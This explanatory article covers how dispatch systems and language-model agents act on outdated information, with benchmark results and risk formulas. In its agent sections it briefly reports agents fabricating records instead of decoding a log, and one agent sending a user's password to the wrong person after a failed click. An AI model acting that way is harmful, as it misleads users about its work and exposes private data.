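# How AI agents and dispatch systems act on stale information about the world

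## What it means to act on stale information

People and programs act on observations, and every observation describes a moment that has already passed. Usually the delay is too short to matter, but sometimes the world has changed enough that an action that would have been right a minute earlier is now wrong. Dispatchers of taxis, ambulances and delivery vans have faced this problem for decades, and AI agents that run errands for people now face it too.

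Suppose a delivery company's dispatcher (the person or program that assigns jobs to vehicles) receives an urgent pickup. The map shows van A 500 metres from the customer and van B parked 900 metres away, so the dispatcher sends van A. But van A's position on the map is a minute old, and the driver has since turned onto a road leading away from the customer. At 40 kilometres an hour, a van covers about 670 metres in a minute, so van A may now be almost 1.2 kilometres away, which would make van B the better choice. The dispatcher compared the two distances correctly, but the distance for van A was out of date.

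The London Ambulance Service had the same problem on a large scale on 26 October 1992, when it began to rely entirely on new software to choose which ambulance to send. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) concluded that the software needed near-perfect information about each vehicle's location and whether its crew was free. The investigators believed that most of the wrong allocations happened because it lacked that information. The computer worked as designed, but it sent several vehicles to one incident or failed to send the closest one. Until that day, staff had used paper copies to correct the record by hand. The new control room made this much harder, and errors accumulated as calls came in.

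The *world state* is the set of facts that decide whether an action will turn out well. The *age* of an observation is the time since the moment it describes, which can be much longer than the time since the report arrived. An observation is *stale* if the fact has since changed enough to matter to the action based on it. *Latency* is the time from the moment an observation describes until an action based on it takes effect.

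It is easy to confuse the time of a fact with the time of its report. Transit operators publish live bus and train positions in the GTFS Realtime format, and the GTFS best-practice guide strongly recommends stamping each position with the time it was measured. Without that stamp, an app has to use the time of the message. An operator can then send a new message every 30 seconds with the same old bus position, and riders will think the position is current.

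### Four delays

Suppose van A's tracking unit takes one position a minute, and took the last at 9:00:00. The radio network needs 10 seconds to deliver it. The position then sits on the screen for 30 seconds, because no newer one exists, until the dispatcher looks at the map. Choosing a van takes 20 seconds. Another 20 go by before the driver has read the message and begun to turn round. The latency is the sum of four delays:

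latency = sensing (30 s) + transmission (10 s) + deliberation (20 s) + effect (20 s) = 80 s

Sensing here includes the time between readings. Together, the first three delays make the position 60 seconds old at the moment of decision.

Control engineers measure the same interval in machines. In *Design of a Networked Controller for a Two-Wheeled Inverted Pendulum Robot* (2018), a controller balances a two-wheeled robot over a network. The interval runs from when the robot reads its sensors to when it applies the resulting command to its motors, and it varies from one cycle to the next. *A Symbolic Approach to the Design of Nonlinear Networked Control Systems* (2012) divides the cycle into smaller steps. The sensor waits for access to the network, the sample travels, the controller computes, and then the command also waits and travels. Data therefore cross the network before the decision and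 again after it, as when the dispatcher's message goes out to the driver.

Much of the work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, uses a coarser split. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) has three parts: the time to observe, to compute and to apply. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, puts the effect of such delays into symbols. If s(t) is the state of the world at time t, an agent whose observations arrive τ steps late sees

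o(t) = s(t − τ)

and chooses its action from that. If the delay falls on the action instead, the next state depends on s(t) and on a(t − τ), the action chosen τ steps ago. Either way an action meets a later world than the one it was meant for. The practical difference is that a delay before the decision has already happened, so a time-stamp can reveal it. A delay after the decision is still to come. The dispatcher has to estimate where the van will be when the driver reads the message.

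When delays vary, reports can also arrive out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) therefore distinguishes when a state occurs, when it reaches the agent and when it is used in a decision. Dispatch software that updates its map with whichever report arrived last can replace a van's newer position with an older one.

### Stale, noisy, missing and false

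A position on a map can be wrong for reasons other than its age. Readings can be noisy, so that they scatter around the true position. London's vehicle-location system depended on radio signals, which were occasionally corrupted in the city. Information can also fail to arrive, and the investigators listed radio black spots and crews too busy at an incident to press the button that reported their status among the possible causes. Their list also includes information that was false from the start. Some crews may have pressed the wrong button on purpose, and some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to.

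These faults need different fixes. Averaging several readings reduces noise but makes staleness worse, because the average position of a moving van lags behind its current position. A newer report fixes staleness, but it will still be wrong if the crew presses the wrong button again. *A review of dynamic vehicle routing problems* makes a similar distinction, classifying problems by the quality of the information and by how it evolves.

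A missing report often leaves a stale status in place. When a crew finishes a job and its "available" signal gets lost, the screen goes on showing the crew as busy. That was true earlier, but nothing on the screen shows that it is now out of date. In London this left the software with fewer ambulances to choose from, which led to more bad allocations.

Age alone does not make a fact stale. A street address written down five years ago is probably still right, while a parking space that was free five minutes ago may well be taken. Van B's position may also be a minute old, but it is still accurate because van B is parked.

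Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, made this point with a monitor that follows a machine through time-stamped reports. The usual measure of age in communications engineering is

age(t) = t − U(t)

where U(t) is the time-stamp of the last report received. It grows by a second every second, even while the machine stays at its normal temperature and the monitor's belief about it is exactly right. They proposed a different measure:

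age of incorrect information(t) = (t − V(t)) × 1[belief ≠ truth]

Here V(t) is the last moment the belief was correct, and the final factor is 1 when the belief is wrong and 0 when it is right. The measure stays at zero while nothing changes. If the machine overheats and the monitor has not received an update, the measure starts to rise, to reflect the damage, which gets worse the longer the machine stays hot. One variant counts only errors above a chosen threshold. This is close to the meaning of "stale" given above, since a van that has moved forward 20 metres at a traffic light is usually still the right van to send.

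Computing this measure requires knowing the truth. In the model of Maatouk and colleagues, the sender can compute it because it observes the machine directly and uses acknowledgements to track the monitor's estimate. A dispatcher is the receiver, and can read an observation's age from its timestamp but has to guess whether it is stale. The best clue is the kind of fact the observation describes. The GTFS guide sets separate age limits on this basis, 90 seconds for vehicle positions and 10 minutes for service alerts. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) sorts 76 test scenarios in a similar way, from published specifications, which hardly change, to reservations, which change from time to time, and stock prices, which can change within seconds.

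### The dynamic vehicle routing problem

The classical vehicle routing problem is to find the best set of routes for a fleet serving a list of customers, given limits such as the capacity of each vehicle. The planner knows every customer before the first van leaves. *Dynamic Multi-Depot Vehicle Routing with Online Requests* (Ardali and Knapp, 2026) describes the dynamic version, in which new requests arrive after the vehicles have set out. The dispatcher has to decide repeatedly which vehicle should serve which request, while the vehicles' locations and spare capacity keep changing.

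Say that at 8:00 a.m. a company plans 40 deliveries, and at 10:20 a customer phones to ask for a pickup. By then the vans have made some deliveries and are on their way to others. The dispatcher cannot start afresh because some decisions are already commitments, meaning that the dispatcher has released them for execution and reversing them would carry a penalty. Replanning means computing a new plan for everything else. It happens at decision points, when the dispatcher may change the plan, and the vans keep driving in the meantime.

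*Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems* (Psaraftis, Wen and Kontovas, 2015) traces the first mention of dynamic vehicle routing to a 1977 Massachusetts Institute of Technology report by Wilson and Colvin. The report described the computer control of a dial-a-ride service in Rochester, New York, where passengers telephoned for a shared vehicle. In 1980, Psaraftis introduced a method that recomputed the best route as the situation changed, and in 1988 gave the definition still in use, that a routing problem is dynamic if its inputs arrive and change while the planner is determining the route. As late as 1999, *In-Time Agent-Based Vehicle Routing with a Stochastic Improvement Heuristic* (Kohout and Erol) reported that most research and every commercial product made a "static-world assumption".

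Computing a plan is a serious source of delay in this field. If a perfect route takes ten minutes to compute, the vans will have moved by the time it is ready. Psaraftis and colleagues give the running time of one exact method for finding the shortest tour through n stops as proportional to n² × 2ⁿ, so each extra stop more than doubles the work. For practical use, they favour heuristics, which are faster but do not guarantee the best answer. Kohout and Erol built a system that finds a partial solution quickly and improves it for as long as time allows.

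The 1988 definition covers when information arrives, but not how old it is by then. A dispatcher who replans after every phone call may still be using van positions that are a minute old.

### The same delays in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out through tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. At each step, the model reads its context, a text containing the user's request and everything that has happened so far, then writes out its reasoning and a tool call. The software runs the tool. It then adds the output to the context for the model to read at the next step, as *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) sets out in formal rules.

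An AI agent relies on its context the way a dispatcher relies on a screen. If the agent finds a free restaurant table at step 3 and tries to book it at step 30, the line reporting the free table remains unchanged in its context, whether or not someone else has taken the table.

| Delay | Dispatcher and van | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The tracking unit takes one position a minute | The tool reads a saved copy of a web page |
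| Transmission | The radio network delivers the position late | A new message waits until the model's next step |
| Deliberation | The dispatcher compares vans | The model writes out its reasoning |
| Effect | The driver reads the message and turns round | The booking site processes the order |

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment that shows how the loop itself can create a delay. The agents work in a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model generates text. Notifications that arrive in that time join a queue, and the software adds them to the context just before the next call to the model. If an email cancelling a meeting arrives while the model is writing the invitation, the model will finish the invitation before the email enters its context.

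Deliberation is the most studied of the four because some models reason at length before acting. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the loop. In the synchronous version, the world moves to its next state only after the model has produced an action. In the real-time version, the world moves at fixed intervals, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates one after another. If no action is ready when the interval ends, the world moves on without one. An agent that needs 300 tokens in a world that moves every 100 misses two moves and acts at the third. Unless the software gives it new observations along the way, it acts on the ones it started with. The paper calls this the "stale state problem".

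They also explain that agents often act as if the world waits for them to think because developers train most agents on tasks, such as coding, where it does. Tests can hide this mistake. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng (2025) points out that many simulators freeze while the model thinks, which makes slow planners look better than they are. Zheng proposes advancing the simulator after each decision by the thinking time multiplied by the frame rate, rounded up. At 30 frames a second, the simulator would advance 75 frames for 2.5 seconds of thought.

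Unlike a human dispatcher, an agent cannot tell from its context whether a tool's output is two seconds or two days old unless the software adds time-stamps. Cheng and colleagues observe that agents by default treat the context as though no time had passed. In their simulated conversations without time-stamps, the models' choices between checking again and answering at once matched people's preferences about as well as random guesses would.

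### Four choices

Anyone holding old information can act on it, look again, wait, or take a safer action. The dispatcher with the minute-old map can act on it by sending van A. That is reasonable if vans in this district rarely get far in a minute, or if a late pickup would do little harm.

Looking again takes the extra work of a refresh, a new observation that replaces the old one. For example, the dispatcher can phone the driver of van A. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) similarly lets a language-model agent query its environment, correct any outdated beliefs, and replan. But agents can also check too often. Cheng and colleagues describe one error in which an agent repeats a tool call for something that will not have changed, such as the radius of the Earth.

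The dispatcher can also hold the job and decide when the next position comes in. This saves a phone call, but the customer waits longer. Waiting has consequences like any other action because the world keeps changing, and the slow agent in the real-time loop waits without having chosen to.

The safer action here is to send van B. It looks 400 metres farther away on the map, but it is parked, so the dispatcher can rely on its position. For an agent booking travel, the safer action might be to buy a refundable fare, which costs more but can be cancelled if the meeting has moved. Choosing the safer action matters most when the alternative can't be undone.

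Checking one observation again takes time, and the others get older in the meantime. By the time van A's driver answers the phone, van B may have left.

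## How language-model agents fail when the world changes

A language-model agent can spend more than half a minute choosing its next action, which is longer than a dispatcher might spend phoning a driver. All the information in the agent's context gets older during that time.

### The world moves while the model reasons

Froger and colleagues measured how much this delay hurts performance in Gaia2, the simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model generates text. The phone has 12 apps, and the benchmark has 1,120 scenarios, sorted by the ability they test. In the Time scenarios, the agent has to act at the right moment. For example, one user wants the agent to ask the colleagues they are meeting that day who is ordering the cab, and to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. A program then compares every action that changed something on the phone with a list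 of correct actions that human annotators wrote, and checks that the agent took each one within its time window.

The more OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoned, the worse it did at these scenarios. With more reasoning, it did much better at the Execution scenarios, which need long chains of actions, such as updating the ages of many contacts.

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Execution scenarios passed | Time scenarios passed |
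|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

To find out how much of this was due to delay, Froger and colleagues reran the Time scenarios without counting the time the model spent generating text. GPT-5's score at the high setting rose from 0 to 34.4%, and the score of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. So in about a third of the scenarios, GPT-5 could work out what to do but took too long. It failed the rest for other reasons. For instance, some scenarios call for several actions at almost the same moment, but the agent could make only one tool call per step.

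An agent may know exactly what is going on and still order the cab too late, so missing a deadline is slightly different from acting on stale information. The Adaptability scenarios come closer to testing the latter. In one, the user is meeting a friend to see a property, and the agent has to change the calendar if the friend writes back to suggest another property or time. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on these scenarios from 19.2% at the minimal setting to 40.4% at the high one. The best score was 42.1%, from Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Reasoning seems to help an agent work out what a change means for its plan, if it has enough time. These models all date from 2025, so current models would probably score higher.

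### Acting while still thinking

An agent can avoid some of this delay by acting before it has finished thinking. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that lets a model start answering while it is still reasoning, which cut the wait for the first token by a factor of up to 80. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents with AsyncLLM, which runs several routines at once on the same model and requires no extra training. Each routine can use what the others have written so far from the model's working memory, without reprocessing the text.

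Yakushev and colleagues tested AsyncLLM on two scenarios from the video game Doom, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. One routine reasons in the background about a course of action, such as turning right until the player is aiming at the rightmost enemy. A faster routine uses that advice and the two latest frames to choose the next move. They compared AsyncLLM with an agent that wrote a short paragraph of reasoning before every move and another that did no reasoning during play. They measured delay in forward passes, which are single runs of the network that usually produce one token each. Over 100 games, AsyncLLM reacted much faster than the agent that reasoned before every move, and it kept the extra reward that came from reasoning.

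Another test measures the trade-off across 34 tasks. The agent monitors a running program's logs for faults such as memory leaks.

| Agent | Correct answers | Forward passes | Share of the log seen before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log first | 61.8% | 8,452 | 100% |
| May answer after each chunk | 47.1% | 6,641 | 59% |
| Also skips chunks that look unimportant | 26.5% | 3,686 | 66% |
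| AsyncLLM | 55.9% | 3,837 | 55% |

The gap between 61.8% and 55.9% is only two tasks because there were so few tasks. AsyncLLM needed less than half as many passes as the agent that read everything. But it ran about two routines at a time, and tokens generated together count as one pass, so it saved more time than computing power.

All four agents had an instruction to consider only resource use and keep their reasoning short. Without it, the model spent so long on unrelated issues that it fell behind the logs, and its accuracy dropped below 10%.

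Yakushev and colleagues point out that acting early also carries a risk, because a fast routine may do something harmful before the slower reasoning can prevent it. The Doom agent's fast routine follows advice that the thinker based on earlier frames, so its plan can be stale even when its view of the game is current.

### An early result stays in the context

Reasoning usually takes seconds or minutes, but an agent may keep relying on an early tool result, such as one showing that a restaurant table is free, for much longer.

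Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, tested agents for a related mistake, which is assuming that an earlier step worked. In one example, an agent has to message several people about their passwords. After messaging Mike, it tries to open a chat with Mark, but the click fails and the screen still shows Mike's chat. The agent carries on as if the click had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike.

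To reproduce such moments exactly, Zhang and colleagues saved the agent's context just before the mistake and had different models choose the next action. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether each choice fitted the evidence in the context. When an earlier action had not worked as expected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted the evidence in 20.5% of cases, and two versions of Llama, Meta's open model, did so in up to 56.4%. The judge agreed with human reviewers only about three-quarters of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The results also cover only models from 2024 and 2025.

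MIRAGE-Bench does not vary the age of a result, so it does not measure how much more often an agent goes wrong 30 steps after a result than three steps after. Its agents also had an advantage over the agent booking a restaurant, because their latest observation showed that something had gone wrong.

### A memory outlives its truth

Many assistants also keep memories from one conversation to the next. Suppose a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg at basketball. They say nothing about cycling, but the assistant should stop suggesting cycle routes. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios like this one and buried the two statements in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. They then tested each scenario in three ways:

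- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a false premise, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since" the user rides daily
- an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week

Some scenarios involve two statements about the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up the utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In others, like the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines another. Averaged over both kinds, the scores were:

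| Model | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that a memory was out of date when asked about that memory. But when a request assumed the old fact was still true, the model accepted that fact more than three-quarters of the time. This matters because people's requests often contain assumptions, and a user with a broken leg may well forget what the assistant has stored.

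The scoring was fairly reliable, as the model that judged the answers agreed with people 95.8% of the time. Some of the scenarios are debatable, though. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but someone on a long trip might write the same thing.

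In STALE the agent has to infer that something has changed. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested whether agents would trust an old map even when they could see that it was wrong. In their test, SpatialSTALE, the agent has to cross a frozen lake of 8 by 8 squares from one corner to the other. About a quarter of the squares are holes, and falling into one ends the run. The agent has a memory of each square, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". Sun and Zhang then change some squares, making about one memory in seven wrong in the main condition. The agent gets the old memories together with a full and correct description of the current lake.

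The table shows how often each model fell into a hole, out of 250 runs per condition. In the last column, the model first compared the memories with the current lake, ten at a time, and software deleted the ones it marked as outdated.

| Model | No memories | Old memories | Old memories, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
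| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell into the hole more than twice as often with the old memories as with none. When it fell, it did so after 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 steps in a successful run, which suggests that it followed the map straight to the hole. Qwen3.6-Plus was hardly affected.

These agents could see the whole lake, so they could safely have ignored the map. An agent usually keeps memories because it can't see everything, and in that case discarding them all also hurts its performance.

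Sun and Zhang also tested whether the models could find outdated memories when the current lake was shown as a picture instead of text. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses outdated memories or flags valid ones. With text, all four models in the table averaged above 0.88. With pictures, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but GLM-5.1 dropped to 0.067. Of the memories in which a square was safe, GLM-5.1 marked about 5% as outdated whether the square was now safe or a hole, so the picture seems to have had almost no influence on its answers.

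### A subagent's result arrives after the task has changed

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of a model that work on their own and report back. Suppose subagent A tests some code and reports that it passes, and subagent B then tidies up the same code. A's report was true when written, but it describes a version that no longer exists, and a reader can't tell this from the report.

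*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks in which subagents work in parallel with a main agent, and software delays each subagent's report until the task reaches a chosen point. In one task, the main agent is negotiating a purchase and has saved a new agreement at $42 when an old offer arrives. It should leave the agreement unchanged. In another, invoice details arrive after the agent has checked its summary table, so it has to correct the table.

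For each task, the researchers wrote down what the agent should change, keep, avoid and check again after the report arrives, along with the right final outcome. The score for handling the report is

score = 100 × (P + Q) / 2

where P is the average mark for those steps, leaving out any that do not apply, and Q is the mark for the outcome. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra added some late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It got two of the three applicable steps right, so P was 2/3. The final proposal was correct, so Q was 1 and the score was 83.3.

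Nine agents attempted every task three times in each of two modes. In asynchronous mode, reports arrived one by one while the main agent worked. In batched mode, the software held all the reports until every subagent had finished.

| Agent | Score for handling the report | Tasks solved, batched | Tasks solved, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.1 | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.7 | 41.3% | 38.8% |
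| Qwen3.7 Plus | 38.2 | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 33.4 | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.1 | 40.2% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6 | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 29.8 | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.1 | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 19.2 | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| Average | 32.6 | 29.7% | 26.0% |

The tasks were solvable despite the agents' low scores. Zeng and colleagues ran a prepared solution from the same starting points as three of the agents, and it scored between 96.4 and 98.8. The agents scored lowest when a report arrived twice (8.6 on average) or a subagent failed (12.2), and higher when they had to ignore outdated reports (40.2). Some of these averages are lower because an agent scored zero if it ended its run before the report arrived.

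All nine agents solved fewer tasks in asynchronous mode, and eight also used more tokens. In one run, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still had a required set of plans, and the shutdown cancelled the subagent before it could deliver them. In a data-recovery task, two agents started work before any report had come in and made up records from assumptions instead of decoding the log. The average drop is only 3.7 percentage points, and the subagents ran separately in each mode, so some of it may be chance. Still, the result suggests that holding the reports until they are all in can help, though this is less attractive when the outside world keeps changing in the meantime.

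Telling agents to replan helped only slightly. When Zeng and colleagues told three of the agents to rebuild their whole remaining plan after every report, the agents' scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and they made 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers did not report whether the agents followed the instruction. Even an agent that did so will build a mistake into its new plan if it wrongly believes an old report.

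### What a better model can fix

Stronger models are clearly better at working out what new information means. On STALE, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 22.4%. Qwen3.6-Plus could read the changed lake from a picture as well as from text, and an old map hurt its performance only slightly. But a good model does not solve the problem by itself. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 45.1 for handling late reports.

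The software around the model also matters. Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems with GPT-4o-mini, and only one, LightMem, did better than the model alone. On the false-premise requests, LightMem found the newer statement 77.5% of the time, but even then the answer was wrong in 99% of cases. LightMem had stored the old and new statements together without determining which was current. When a new statement came in, the old one it contradicted was often among the closest matches, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update.

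Chao and colleagues built a memory system, CUPMem, that reviews older memories as soon as new information arrives. It looks for those the new information might affect, even indirectly, and decides whether to keep, retire or replace each one, or mark it as unresolved. With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro without it. Most of the advantage came from false premises, where CUPMem scored 76.5% and Gemini 22.0%. Gemini still led on ordinary requests, by 63.0% to 37.5%. A memory system can stop an agent from accepting an outdated fact, but the model still has to work out what the new fact means for its task.

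The way the software queries the model can also make a big difference. When Sun and Zhang had GPT-4o check all 64 memories of the lake in a single query, it still fell into a hole in 66.0% of runs, compared with 31.6% when it checked them ten at a time. Perfect information about which memories were outdated brought no detectable further improvement. The remaining falls came from bad moves, so a better filter can't prevent them, though a better model might.

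Better reasoning may not reduce delay, because a model that reasons better may also reason for longer. How much this matters depends on how fast the servers generate text and whether the software can give the model new information while it is still reasoning. If nothing in the context reveals a change, no model can detect it by reasoning. It can only estimate how likely the change is, for example the chance that a restaurant table has been taken, given how long ago it was last seen to be free.

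## How the risk of error grows with the age of an observation

To estimate how likely a fact is to have changed, an agent needs a model of how it changes. The simplest model describes a quantity that moves up and down at random, such as the water level in a river. Chang (2026), in *TRW*, uses this model to study when an AI system may send rescue boats through flooded waterways based on old information.

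### A river that wanders

Suppose a rescue boat can pass under a bridge if the river rises less than 20 cm. Each hour, the level is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 cm. The river rises 40 cm in four hours only if all four changes are upward, which has a 1 in 16 chance. More often, some of the changes cancel out.

Because of this cancelling, the typical change grows more slowly than the elapsed time. The standard deviation is the usual measure of this change, and when moves are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up. After one hour the standard deviation is 10 cm, and after four hours it is √(4 × 10²) = 20 cm, only twice as much.

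Real rivers change continuously, so the model replaces the hourly moves with a great many tiny ones. The total change then follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ√s. Here s is the age of the last measurement, and σ is the volatility, which is 10 cm per square-root hour for this river. If the last measurement found the river a distance d below the limit, the chance that it is now above the limit is

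risk = Φ(−d / (σ√s))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. After one hour, the limit is two standard deviations away and the risk is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. After four hours it is one standard deviation away, and the risk is 15.9%.

The risk is only 0.003% after 15 minutes. It then climbs quickly before levelling off towards 50%, because the starting level hardly matters after a long time. The risk also depends strongly on how far below the limit the river started. If it had started 40 cm below, the risk would have taken four hours to reach 2.3% instead of one.

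### When the condition must hold throughout

The formula gives the risk at a single moment, which is enough for an instantaneous action. But a boat on a four-hour trip may need the water to stay below the limit the whole way. In Flood-SAR, the simulator that Chang built, the order to dispatch a boat depends on conditions at a single moment, while the journey depends on conditions throughout.

If the trip begins when someone measures the river, the river is exactly twice as likely to reach the limit during the trip as to be above it at the end. Once the river reaches the limit, it is equally likely to end the trip above or below it, so it ends above the limit in half of the cases where it reaches it. Those are the only cases in which it can end above the limit, because it must reach the limit before rising past it.

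| Age of the measurement | Above the limit at that moment | Above the limit at any time since |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.003% | 0.006% |
| 1 hour | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 4 hours | 15.9% | 31.7% |
| 16 hours | 30.9% | 61.7% |

A trip that starts later carries less than double the risk, because a rise that ends before the boat leaves does no harm. The risk is about 25% for a one-hour trip that starts three hours after the measurement.

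### The latency floor

Now suppose measurements take an hour to reach the dispatcher. Even if someone read the gauge every minute, the newest reading behind any order would be at least an hour old when the order took effect. Chang proves that this delay leaves some risk of error however often the gauge is read.

The proof is short. Call the shortest possible delay δ. When the boat goes, the last usable reading is at least δ old. In this model the river's movements in separate periods are independent, so the earlier readings contain no information about how it has moved since. That movement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of at least σ√δ. If the last reading found the river a distance d below the limit, then

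risk ≥ Φ(−d / (σ√δ))

With a delay of one hour, the risk is at least 2.3% if the river was last seen 20 cm from the limit, and at least 15.9% if it was 10 cm away. More frequent readings still help, since without them the newest might be three hours old. They may also show that the river has come closer to the limit, in which case the dispatcher can hold the boat. Holding it avoids the risk entirely, but people go on waiting for rescue. If the dispatcher has to send the boat in at least half of the cases where the river was last seen 20 cm from the limit, the overall risk across those cases is at least 1.1%.

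A better predictor that works from the same readings does not lower the minimum risk either, because those readings do not cover the last hour. It could help the dispatcher choose better moments to send boats, but whenever the last reading was 20 cm below the limit, the risk is at least 2.3% with any predictor.

Other kinds of observation can reduce the risk. Chang notes that upstream gauges make a real river's level fairly predictable hours ahead, but leaves open how much of the floor would then remain. In the formula, σ should cover only the movement that is unpredictable from the observations. If an upstream gauge halved σ to 5 cm per square-root hour, and the forecast still put the river 20 cm below the limit, the risk after an hour would fall from 2.3% to 0.003%, and it would reach zero only if the gauge made the level fully predictable.

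### Where the model breaks

Floods do not wander evenly up and down. If the river also rises at a steady μ centimetres per hour, the risk at a given moment becomes

risk = Φ((μs − d) / (σ√s))

| Trend | After 1 hour | After 4 hours | After 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Rising 5 cm an hour | 6.7% | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| Falling 5 cm an hour | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

When the river is falling, the risk peaks after four hours and then declines, so it can be safer to send the boat based on an older reading. The doubling rule also fails once there is a trend. Chang checked the basic formula on synthetic data but did not rely on its exact numbers for floods, because flood water tends to rise.

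Sudden jumps are a different problem. If a levee breaks, the river may rise by a metre within minutes, and it hardly matters whether it was 20 or 40 cm below the limit. Facts with a yes-or-no answer can only change by jumping. A restaurant table is free or taken, with no distance that shrinks beforehand. If tables go at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that a table has gone after s hours is

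risk = 1 − e^(−λs)

For tables that stay free for two hours on average, λ is 0.5 per hour. The risk is 12% after 15 minutes, 39% after an hour and 86% after four hours. This risk starts to climb at once, unlike the river's, so even a fairly fresh observation may be unsafe.

In practice, someone has to estimate such chances from records. Chang estimated the chance that a simulated route would stay open until a boat arrived. The software's raw probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 33 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to about 300,000 past cases cut the gap to under half a point, and the gap stayed that small on 62,977 new cases. However, most of these routes were almost certainly open or almost certainly closed, so the result is weaker evidence about doubtful cases. It also covers only predictions one step ahead.

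When a quantity repeats itself, an older observation can be a better guide than a newer one. In a tidal river, a reading from about twelve and a half hours ago may be closer to the current level than one from six hours ago, because the tide has completed a full cycle. In *How Does Data Freshness Affect Real-time Supervised Learning?*, Shisher and Sun (2022) trained neural networks to predict changing quantities. They found that the error grew steadily with the age of the input in video prediction, but rose and fell in temperature prediction.

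Whether predictions always get worse as an observation ages depends on how close the process is to a Markov chain, whose future depends only on its present state. In a Markov chain, older states add nothing once the newest is known, so the best possible prediction can only get worse with age. The further a process is from a Markov chain, the less this holds. *On the Monotonicity of Information Aging* (2024) confirms this with exact formulas for processes in which each value depends on several earlier ones. These results compare using one input with using another in its place, but a forecaster who keeps the old readings does no worse by adding a new one.

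### Planning from the last observation and the actions since

The river changes regardless of what the dispatcher does. But often an agent's own actions cause part of the change since its last observation, and the agent can use its record of those actions to account for that part before it sees the results.

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and rewards for the results. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so an agent that sees the current state can ignore everything earlier and still act as well as possible.

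A delay breaks this. *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Walsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of driving a Mars rover from Earth. If the rover moves on a 10-by-10 grid and its reports arrive three steps late, the last report might show it in the middle, though the operator has since sent it north, north and east. Had the operator sent it south three times instead, the last report would be the same, but the best next command might be very different.

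The remedy is to treat the last observation and all the actions since as a single, larger state. With a delay of k steps, it is

x(t) = (s(t − k), a(t − k), …, a(t − 1))

The next report shows the result of the oldest action on the list. That result depends only on the last observed state and that action, which are both in x(t). The software then drops the oldest action and adds the new one to the end, which gives the next larger state. So the next x depends only on the current x and the new action, as a Markov decision process requires. The rewards are uncertain because the agent does not know the rover's true position, but their expected values also follow from x(t).

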